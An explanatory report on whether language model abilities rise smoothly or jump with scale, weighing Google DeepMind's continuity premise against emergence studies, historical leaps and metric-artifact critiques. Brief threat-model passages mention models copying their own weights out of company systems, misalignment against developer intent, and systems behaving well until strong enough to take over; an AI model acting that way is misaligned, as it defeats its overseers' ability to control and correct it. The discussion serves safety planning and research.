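# Do language models gain abilities smoothly or in jumps? The evidence and the continuity premise in AI safety plans

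## The continuity premise and what would count against it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by feeding it text, comparing each prediction with the piece that follows, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Chatbots and coding assistants are language models with further training and, often, access to tools such as a web browser.

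Training computation, or compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It differs so much between models that researchers count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text from web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it with example answers, ratings, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

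Developers track pretraining with a single number, the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for people, so researchers measure that with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software, with a rule for scoring the answers.

Much of the improvement in language models has come from making them bigger and training them on more data. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether abilities grow gradually as models are scaled up this way or appear suddenly. The answer matters for safety because a laboratory that can anticipate a dangerous ability has time to prepare for it.

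### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built a safety plan on the continuity premise. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) announced the plan on 2 April 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the announcement describes as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The plan is a long technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It concentrates on two routes to severe harm: misuse, where a user directs a system to do damage, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

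Shah and colleagues list five assumptions about how AI will develop. The first four are that the present way of building AI will continue, that human ability is not a ceiling for AI, that the timing is unknown but powerful systems by 2030 are plausible, and that AI that automates research could accelerate progress. The fifth, which they call "approximate continuity", is the continuity premise. It holds that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Because the premise concerns general capabilities, meaning performance across many kinds of task, a leap in one narrow skill does not contradict it.

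As an extreme example of what the premise excludes, the paper describes a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Its authors think such a step would very likely lead to a major problem they had not foreseen.

Without a step of that kind, a laboratory can test its safeguards on the models it has, fix the failures it finds, and test again on the next, somewhat stronger model. An assumption that fails only at higher levels of ability should then fail visibly and mildly before much depends on it. The laboratory can also build safeguards before they are needed. Shah and colleagues mention better detection of misuse as models improve at hacking, and stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) before models can copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

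*Continuity assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that continuous progress gives overseers time to react. They can notice some critical quantity climbing more steeply and slow down or halt. In a truly discontinuous world, they are usually doomed at the moment of the jump. The essay also warns that continuity does not solve alignment and may make some of its problems harder.

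The premise also means that the safeguards only have to hold against abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not against arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues use it to postpone several kinds of risk: models whose goals drift as they learn new concepts while reasoning, systems that edit their own weights, and superintelligence. They expect to foresee each of these before it arrives, provided that safety research accelerates along with everything else. If the premise fails, the plan is therefore least complete for the most capable systems.

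Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, described the planning horizon in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, transcribed as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. Speaking for himself and not for the company, Shah said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the issue, and does not try to forecast every problem AI will raise. If the team were unprepared for what was coming, he said, it might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. He also conceded that learning by iteration has a limit. At some point AI systems go from too weak to take over to strong enough to do so, and safety techniques have to keep working after that change, even on a system that behaves well until then.

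Laboratories still need foresight. The premise justifies an easy form of it, extrapolating trends, but extrapolation is only as good as a laboratory's knowledge of what its present models can do. Shah and colleagues therefore value releasing models in stages, because users collectively will probably discover an ability that the company's own testers missed.

### Inputs and calendar time

The premise places no limit on how fast AI improves from one year to the next. A little notation makes this clearer. Let C be general capability on some score, let I be the amount of inputs, and let f be the function that turns inputs into capability:

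C(t) = f(I(t))

The speed of progress at time t is then

dC/dt = f′(I) × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which inputs grow, and f′(I) is the capability gained per extra unit of input. The continuity premise concerns the shape of f and places no limit on how fast inputs grow.

Suppose f adds ten points to a score for every order of magnitude of input. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If inputs as a whole grow at that pace, the score rises by six points a year. If automated researchers then push the growth of inputs to a hundredfold a year, the score rises by twenty points a year, and its plot against time turns sharply upwards. The premise still holds because f has not changed. However, a rise of thirty points from a single fourfold increase in inputs would be a jump and would count against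 the premise.

A continuous curve can still be very steep. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count a drastic enough acceleration in capabilities as a jump, because it has much the same consequences. They measure this acceleration relative to compute, research effort and data. In the made-up case, the premise could fail if, over some stretch, each order of magnitude suddenly added sixty points instead of ten, even if no single model stood apart from its neighbours.

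They apply the same reasoning to AI that does AI research. Once models reach expert level at machine-learning research, they see a significant chance of a large discontinuous jump with respect to time. The premise would still hold, because the automated researchers' labour is itself an input. They propose having AI do much of the safety work too, so that the jump is closer to trend relative to the amount of thinking that went into preparing for it. This helps a laboratory with many automated safety researchers more than it helps a regulator or an outside auditor, who still needs weeks to read a report.

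The distinction between a jump and fast, continuous progress predates the plan. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. It argues that AI safety researchers had lost confidence specifically in the discontinuous kind but kept their basic assumptions.

Defining the premise by inputs makes it hard for outsiders to check. Release dates and benchmark scores are public, but compute estimates exist for only some models, and hardly anyone outside a company knows how much research effort went into a given model. A surprising score may therefore reflect a jump in f or a large, unannounced increase in I.

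### How much surprise the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues accept some unpredictability, but less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, which cost money. A company can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but it cannot operate that way permanently, and if anything at all might happen next, adequate protection becomes unaffordable. They therefore name three conditions that sudden improvements must jointly meet, and the evidence from language models should be tested against these tolerances.

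Under the continuity premise, no jump should be so large that a model goes from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The paper argues that the harms of most concern require a system to carry out complex plans, which demand reliability. A plan of twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about one time in eight; at 50% a step, it works about once in a million attempts. A model that jumps from very poor to mediocre at the individual steps is therefore still far from completing the plan. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rough figure for this limit, a move from chance-level accuracy to above 90% in one round of scaling. The argument is weaker where failure has no consequences for the attacker, because someone who can try the same break-in a thousand times does not need a reliable tool.

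Surprises should be rare enough for the company to deal with each at reasonable expense. This condition has no numerical threshold, and any threshold would depend on how long a response takes. One surprise a year may be manageable if the team needs two months to build a new safeguard, but ruinous if it needs eighteen.

**Not too general.** A sudden improvement should stay within a narrow capability. Real tasks require many abilities at once, so a model that suddenly improves in one will probably be limited by the others. If all its abilities improved suddenly together, that bottleneck would be gone. This tolerance is the closest to the definition of the premise, which is that general capability does not jump.

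The plan requires all of these conditions to hold, so it does not allow for a development that breaches any one of them. The conditions still permit many changes that look dramatic on a graph. An emergent ability is one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not predict. Such an ability is compatible with the plan if it is narrow, does not suddenly become reliable, and few others emerge alongside it.

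### The case for expecting few jumps

Shah and colleagues defend the premise with four claims:

1. In technologies that people work hard to improve, large jumps are rare.
2. Scaling up language models in the ordinary way has tended not to produce large, sudden jumps in general capabilities, as broad benchmarks measure them.
3. Unpredictable gains on narrow tasks do happen, but fairly infrequently, and they almost never run from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling.
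4. Specific proposals for how a future jump might come about seem unlikely.

They judge the evidence as a whole "relatively robust" but advise caution because no theory rules out jumps. Claim 1 comes from outside AI, while claims 2 and 3 depend on measurements of language models.

The argument for the continuity premise starts from the scale of the work. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving general AI capabilities, and this effort is divided among many subproblems. Some subproblems complement one another, as an engine and its brakes do, so solving one makes another the bottleneck. Others substitute for one another, so total progress is the sum of many contributions. If those contributions are partly independent, their ups and downs tend to cancel. With n equal and fully independent streams of work, the variation in total progress, as a share of the total,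 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer single insights that could produce a jump.

The historical check comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched past technologies for leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. The group recorded every leap of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. It labelled a leap robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

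*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends contained at least one leap of more than ten years' progress. Ten events produced leaps that were both large and robust, among them the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. The paper puts the average rate of such leaps at about 0.1% per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so these figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

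On the whole, this evidence is supportive, but in the same data, large, robust leaps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". She left open whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them, and claim 1 depends on the answer.

There is indirect evidence that technologies improve more smoothly on the measures their developers care about most, because leaps clustered in features that were nobody's main goal. Product features such as ship size averaged 4.6 leaps per trend, against 0.7 for all other measures. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War built to frighten Parisians, fired shells 25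 miles into the air, when the earlier record known to the researchers was about one mile. General AI capability is much closer to what developers want, so on this pattern it should advance with fewer jumps.

How well the history fits the premise depends on what progress is measured against. AI Impacts measures each advance against time, but the premise is about inputs. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best of those explosives. But the Manhattan Project, which produced them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Measured against spending, the jump would be smaller but would not disappear. Some of the historical jumps may therefore be cases where inputs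 surged and f stayed fairly smooth.

The thresholds are a more serious difficulty. The smallest leap that AI Impacts records is ten years, while safety plans for AI work in months. The group's two AI trends show how large an advance this threshold can miss. The rating of the best chess programs contained no leap above ten years between 1984 and 2018, and the point Grace singles out, in 2008, was four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Both trends count as smooth under the ten-year threshold, but a language model four years ahead of trend would upset every schedule in the field. The historical record makes century-sized leaps in AI look improbable, but it provides little evidence about the leaps of six or twelve months that matter to a laboratory.

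Shah and colleagues name a case that may fall outside the comparison. If an entirely new approach replaced today's methods, they would have to rethink the whole plan. A radically different training technique within today's approach is a more awkward case. It would probably follow a smooth curve of its own, as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) did when it overtook an older design, the LSTM. But that curve could start well above the existing one, so the switch would look like a jump. They consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

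History gives some reason to take the exception seriously, because several of the ten great leaps came from a new kind of thing overtaking an old one. In 1986 physicists found the first of a new family of superconductors. That material was 26 years ahead of the trend for the warmest working temperature, and another member of the family, found the next year, was 140 years ahead. Progress also sped up, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a leap. Grace calls this a quick observation in need of checking. If it holds, a jump is also a sign that more fast progress is coming, which bears on the tolerance for frequency.

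The same history bears on the fourth claim. Shah and colleagues find arguments about thresholds the most compelling of the specific arguments for future jumps. Reasoning might become coherent enough at some level to unlock many abilities at once. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, yet leaps in them are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds no compelling reason to think a large leap is more likely in AI than the low base rate implies, though it treats the question as open.

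Thresholds did, however, cause some of the largest leaps on record. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace points out that someone observing rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the missile jump. This matters for safety plans because a jump in the headline measure can be foreseeable to someone who tracks the right underlying component.

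### Months ahead of trend

The years-early measure works just as well on the shorter timescale of language models. A line fitted to the earlier results gives a predicted date for the new result. The number of months from the actual date to the predicted date is how far the model is ahead of trend.

Suppose the top score on a broad index has been rising by two points a month and would reach 140 in June if the trend continued. If a model released that June scores 152, it is 12 points above the trend. The trend would take another six months to rise that far, so the model is six months ahead. For quantities that double at a regular pace, the lead is the number of doublings above trend multiplied by the doubling time.

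The result depends on the fitted line. If a steeper line, rising three points a month, passes through the same value in June, the lead falls from six months to four. The result also depends on the scatter around the line. If earlier models commonly landed five months to either side of it, a six-month lead is hardly surprising.

A lead measured in months also has to be converted into inputs before it can count against the continuity premise. With compute growing fourfold a year, a six-month lead corresponds to a doubling of compute. If compute were the only input and the June model had used twice as much as the trend implied, its ability would match what f predicts, and there would be no jump. If it had used only the amount the trend implied, something else, such as a better training method, would have to explain the lead.

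If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability ahead of the trend, the people building safeguards lose preparation time. A laboratory that starts work nine months before the projected date has three months to prepare if the model arrives six months early, whatever the cause.

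## Gains on tasks and benchmarks as models are scaled up

Researchers usually look for jumps by comparing the scores of models of increasing size. Most of these studies date from 2022 to 2024 and cover models far weaker than today's. They are still the main evidence on the effects of larger pretraining runs, and Shah and colleagues base two of their four claims on them.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

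*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects the best-known evidence of sudden gains. The definition of an emergent ability given earlier comes from this paper and is the most used in the academic literature, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

Wei and colleagues plotted published scores from several families of models against training compute. They selected tasks on which scores stayed near the level of random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rose well above that level. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model's input contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, with no further training. Because the tasks were selected for the shape of their curves, the plots show that such curves exist but not that they are common.

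Arithmetic is one example of a sudden gain. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise at about 10²³ operations.

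MMLU is a broader test, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to mathematics, and guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Benchmark scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise with more scale, as they did on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. Its developers wrongly suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and proposed trying a different design of similar size. PaLM, a later family of Google models, beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations without any such redesign.

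Performance also depended on factors other than compute. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. These gains are jumps relative to compute alone, but they may not be relative to all the inputs the continuity premise counts, which include data and research effort.

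### Smooth averages

In response to this evidence, Google DeepMind's plan cites results for whole benchmarks and groups of benchmarks. Owen (2024) extrapolated overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across one order of magnitude of compute and found errors of up to 20 percentage points. A 20-point error would be larger than the entire MMLU gain from GPT-3.5 (70.0%) to GPT-4 (86.4%), models that outside estimates put roughly one order of magnitude of compute apart.

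A much tighter forecast comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 small models on three collections of text and predicted the results of larger ones in two steps. They first predicted a model's loss, L, from its compute and the amount of text per weight. Then they turned loss into an average error rate over 17 tasks:

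Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that a very poor model approaches, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the prediction was within one percentage point of the true average and took 20 times less compute than training the model.

Predictions for single tasks were far worse than predictions for the average over the 17 tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of its true value, depending on the training text. The predicted average was off by less than 3% in every case.

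The choice of tasks also favours smoothness. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million weights already beat chance by ten points. This filter removes the tasks on which an ability might later emerge. It was still a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their results. Their largest model also used only about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than the level at which GPT-3 learned arithmetic.

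Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training anything. They took the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Within a family f, each component S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

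S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. Shah and colleagues point out that the first component rises smoothly with compute over five orders of magnitude, and they interpret it as something like general competence.

A benchmark average can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and a model's score on each goes straight from 0% to 100% when compute passes that task's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly across four orders of magnitude, the average rises by 25 points for every tenfold increase in compute, in almost a straight line, even though 50 tasks jump in each of those steps. But if 100 of the tasks depend on one shared skill, the average jumps by 50 points when a model acquires it. A smooth average is therefore good evidence that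 jumps do not cluster, but no evidence that individual tasks improve gradually.

### From chance to above 90%

Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence for models that went from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. They found only a few examples, and name two. They say the jump was no more than 50 points on most tasks with reported emergence.

One of their examples is MAWPS, a set of math word problems. The scores come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the emergence paper. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the model's input include intermediate steps, which leads the model to write out its own steps before answering.

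Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning steps before answering, helps only models above a certain size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9% but slightly lowered the smallest model's, from 4.9% to 4.1%. The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Tests on small models alone would not have shown that the method was useful.

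The table gives MAWPS scores with chain-of-thought prompting. The compute figures for each model family come from Wei and colleagues' paper on emergence.

| Model (billions of weights) | Training compute (operations) | MAWPS score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (6.7) | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.5% |
| GPT-3 (175) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 87.1% |
| LaMDA (8) | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 4.8% |
| LaMDA (68) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 30.6% |
| LaMDA (137) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 57.9% |
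| PaLM (8) | 3.7 × 10²² | 30.5% |
| PaLM (62) | 2.9 × 10²³ | 80.3% |
| PaLM (540) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 93.3% |

GPT-3 improves enormously, but its score ends just below 90% and the gain took 26 times as much compute. The gain may also overstate the effect of scale, because Wei and colleagues used versions with extra training and could only presume their sizes. PaLM rises from 30.5% to above 90%, but over two roughly eightfold increases in scale. Plotted together, the GPT-3 and PaLM results form a steep S-shaped curve with no visible break. The LaMDA models fall below that curve, which shows that models trained with equal compute can differ in ability.

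Ruan and colleagues explain how widely spaced models can make such a curve look like a step. A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute, and let a task's score follow

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − x₀)))

where x₀ is the point at which the score reaches 50%. Two models on either side of x₀, with a 32-fold difference in compute, would score 5% and 95%. Two more models spaced evenly between them would score 27% and 73%. The largest single step falls from 90 points to 46, although the underlying curve is the same.

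A laboratory gets the benefit only if it has the intermediate models. If its next model uses 32 times as much compute as its last, it will see the 90-point step whatever the shape of the true curve. Shah and colleagues describe even tenfold increases in compute between models as rare, though not unheard of. At the fourfold yearly growth they cite, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A laboratory can also fill the gap by testing partly trained versions of a new model.

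Hindsight Neglect, the plan's other example, is harder to explain by spacing. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues collected the task through a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the result. In the solved examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that judges by the result gets it wrong. Scores fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

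OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites this reversal as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Extrapolation would have got even the direction of change wrong. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but the estimates that Shah and colleagues use imply a roughly tenfold increase.

Hindsight Neglect is weak evidence about ordinary abilities, because the contest selected for odd behaviour, rewarding 11 of 99 submissions. However, the reversal also occurred on other tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports several contest tasks on which scores fell and then recovered in larger models, although the best model often still scored close to chance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect.

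The record on size mostly supports the plan, but the 90% threshold is generous. PaLM's first scale-up raised its MAWPS score from 30.5% to 80.3%, which does not cross it. With an 80% chance of success at each step, the twenty-step plan from earlier would work about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

### How often tasks depart from the curve

The plan's claim that unpredictable gains are fairly infrequent has less support. Two researchers who worked on the emergence paper sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent. Scores rose smoothly on another 58 and stayed at chance on 45, and the remaining 40 tasks fitted none of these groups. Scores on 42 of the emergent tasks first rose above chance with a PaLM model.

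These counts depend on judgement. BIG-Bench's creators had devised their own measures, called "linearity" for steady improvement and "breakthroughness" for sudden improvement. According to Berti and colleagues, the task of identifying chemical elements scored high on breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues list a task of that name among the smooth ones. How a test marks partly correct answers can also create or remove a jump.

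Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. The share was high among analogy and social reasoning tasks but fairly low among arithmetic tasks, even though arithmetic is the classic example. Most of the 42 tasks that emerged with PaLM were harmless, such as guessing a film from a row of emoji, and a laboratory does not need to respond to gains like these. It does need a way to notice the few sudden gains that matter, and a task's topic is a poor guide to where they will occur.

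*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues chose their 17. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Only the breakthrough cases among the remaining 61% are sudden gains, so that figure is not a rate of jumps. Some of the other tasks may have shown no trend because the models were too small to do them. On most of the tasks studied, a curve fitted to small models would not have reliably predicted the performance of larger ones.

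Small changes in the set-up altered the curves too. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks, and the trends visibly differed between the projects on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose cleanly in one project but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. A safety team therefore cannot assume that a published curve fits its own models.

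Later results are more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, instead of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, a simple formula fitted several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors compound. Part of the unreliability of earlier forecasts therefore came from the forecasting method. But the models had at most 17 billion weights and were trained on at most 350 billion tokens, so they used at most about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute.

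*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the view that no single formula fits every task, since performance improves on some, levels off on others and gets worse on others still. It trains a neural network on the histories of public models to predict how accuracy will change. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. But a small average error can hide the few large errors that a safety team would care about.

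Some emergent abilities can also be predicted from other scores. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted curves to weaker models, using the components from their analysis, and could often predict where stronger models would rise from near chance to high scores. They also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, which held up for models released in the following months, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The same approach predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger models. Predictions based on training compute alone were much less accurate.

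This is encouraging, but a forecaster has to know which task to forecast, and somebody must already have written a test for it. OpenAI ran into a related limit before GPT-4's release. It accurately predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, but only for problems that each of the smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts. The method does not cover abilities that small models do not show at all.

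### Whether abilities jump together

A jump across many abilities at once would undermine the plan most, and these studies contain no clear case of one. MMLU comes closest, because it covers 57 subjects and its average stayed at chance before rising. But DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families had no model between about 7 billion weights and their largest versions, a gap of 43-fold in compute for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla, so it is unclear whether the subjects improved together or one after another. Humanities and social sciences gained most over the gap, and science and mathematics least.

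The single component that Ruan and colleagues found is the best evidence for smooth general progress, but it also exposes a weakness in one part of the plan's argument, which is that a model that suddenly improves in one ability will be held back by the others. If one underlying score accounts for nearly 80% of the differences between models, then abilities mostly rise and fall together. Anything that suddenly raised that score would raise most abilities with it, leaving few weak ones to hold the model back. Within each family, the score has so far risen steadily with compute, though a better training recipe can give one family a higher score than another at the same compute.

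Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide a way to watch for such shifts. They collected results on six benchmarks from about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a score near the top of what models of the period reach after post-training. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The fitted curves are smooth by construction, so they cannot show a step. A step would instead appear as a group of new models scoring above the earlier curve at the same pretraining compute.

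Most of the earlier studies could not have detected a shift of that kind. Gadre and colleagues left out post-training, and Ruan and colleagues used models without it for their main analysis. Their smooth curves describe what happens when a developer repeats roughly the same training recipe with more compute, so the curves do not rule out a broad jump from a change in the recipe.

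## Whether sudden gains come from the choice of metric

The hand count that classed about a third of BIG-Bench's tasks as emergent used each task's scoring rule as given. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford University, challenged that step in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers, while the models themselves improve gradually. Google DeepMind draws on this argument in its plan, suggesting that measurement may explain the dramatic jumps on single tasks.

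### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the average score is pⁿ. A partial-credit rule that counts wrong tokens gives an average of n(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give these results:

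| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 50% to 80%, the model eliminates three of its five errors but gains only 11 points on exact match. Eliminating another one and a half errors then adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

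Small tests make the rise look more abrupt. The lowest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%, so a model whose true score is 0.1% will usually get nothing right and seem to lack the ability. Wide gaps between the sizes of the models tested add to the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues relate p, the probability of the correct token, to model size through the model's loss. Since p is e^(−loss), the exact-match score on an n-token answer is e^(−n × loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, as they assume, the score follows an S-shaped curve.

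The same formula limits how much the scoring rule can explain. To go from 5% to 90% on exact match, a model has to cut its loss per token by a factor of about 28, however long the answer is. A longer answer only shifts the rise to larger models. If a score went from 5% to 90% after a tenfold increase in model size, the loss per token on that task would also have fallen 28-fold, which would be an unusually large gain on any metric.

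### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

The Stanford researchers first tested the argument by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement looked smooth. When they added test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

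Other results for GPT-3 allow a rough check. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer is treated as three independent digits, these scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per tenfold increase in size, the exact-match score rose by about 21 points between the first two models and 64 between the last two, while per-digit accuracy rose by about 64 points and then 44. The acceleration therefore disappears when accuracy is measured per digit, although per-digit accuracy still more than doubles between the two largest models.

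Berti and colleagues question whether the published curves are smooth. They point out that one plot has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also object that the researchers compared their formula with the data by eye, without a statistical test.

For BIG-Bench, the researchers reasoned that an ability that truly jumps should do so under every reasonable metric. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate, hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, two pass-or-fail metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model rates the correct option highest.

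These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The first uses a formula that divides the full range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues report that only results above 100 counted as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, so their results would not count. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics, because the most common metrics would account for most of the jumps even if they did not cause them.

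Re-scoring the same answers avoids both problems. The researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and re-scored the answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. However, the check covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them had shown no emergence under the original metric.

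The team also created jumps on purpose in image models, which were not known for them. In networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way.

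According to the paper, language models may still have emergent abilities, and only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in speaking to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's more cautious claim.

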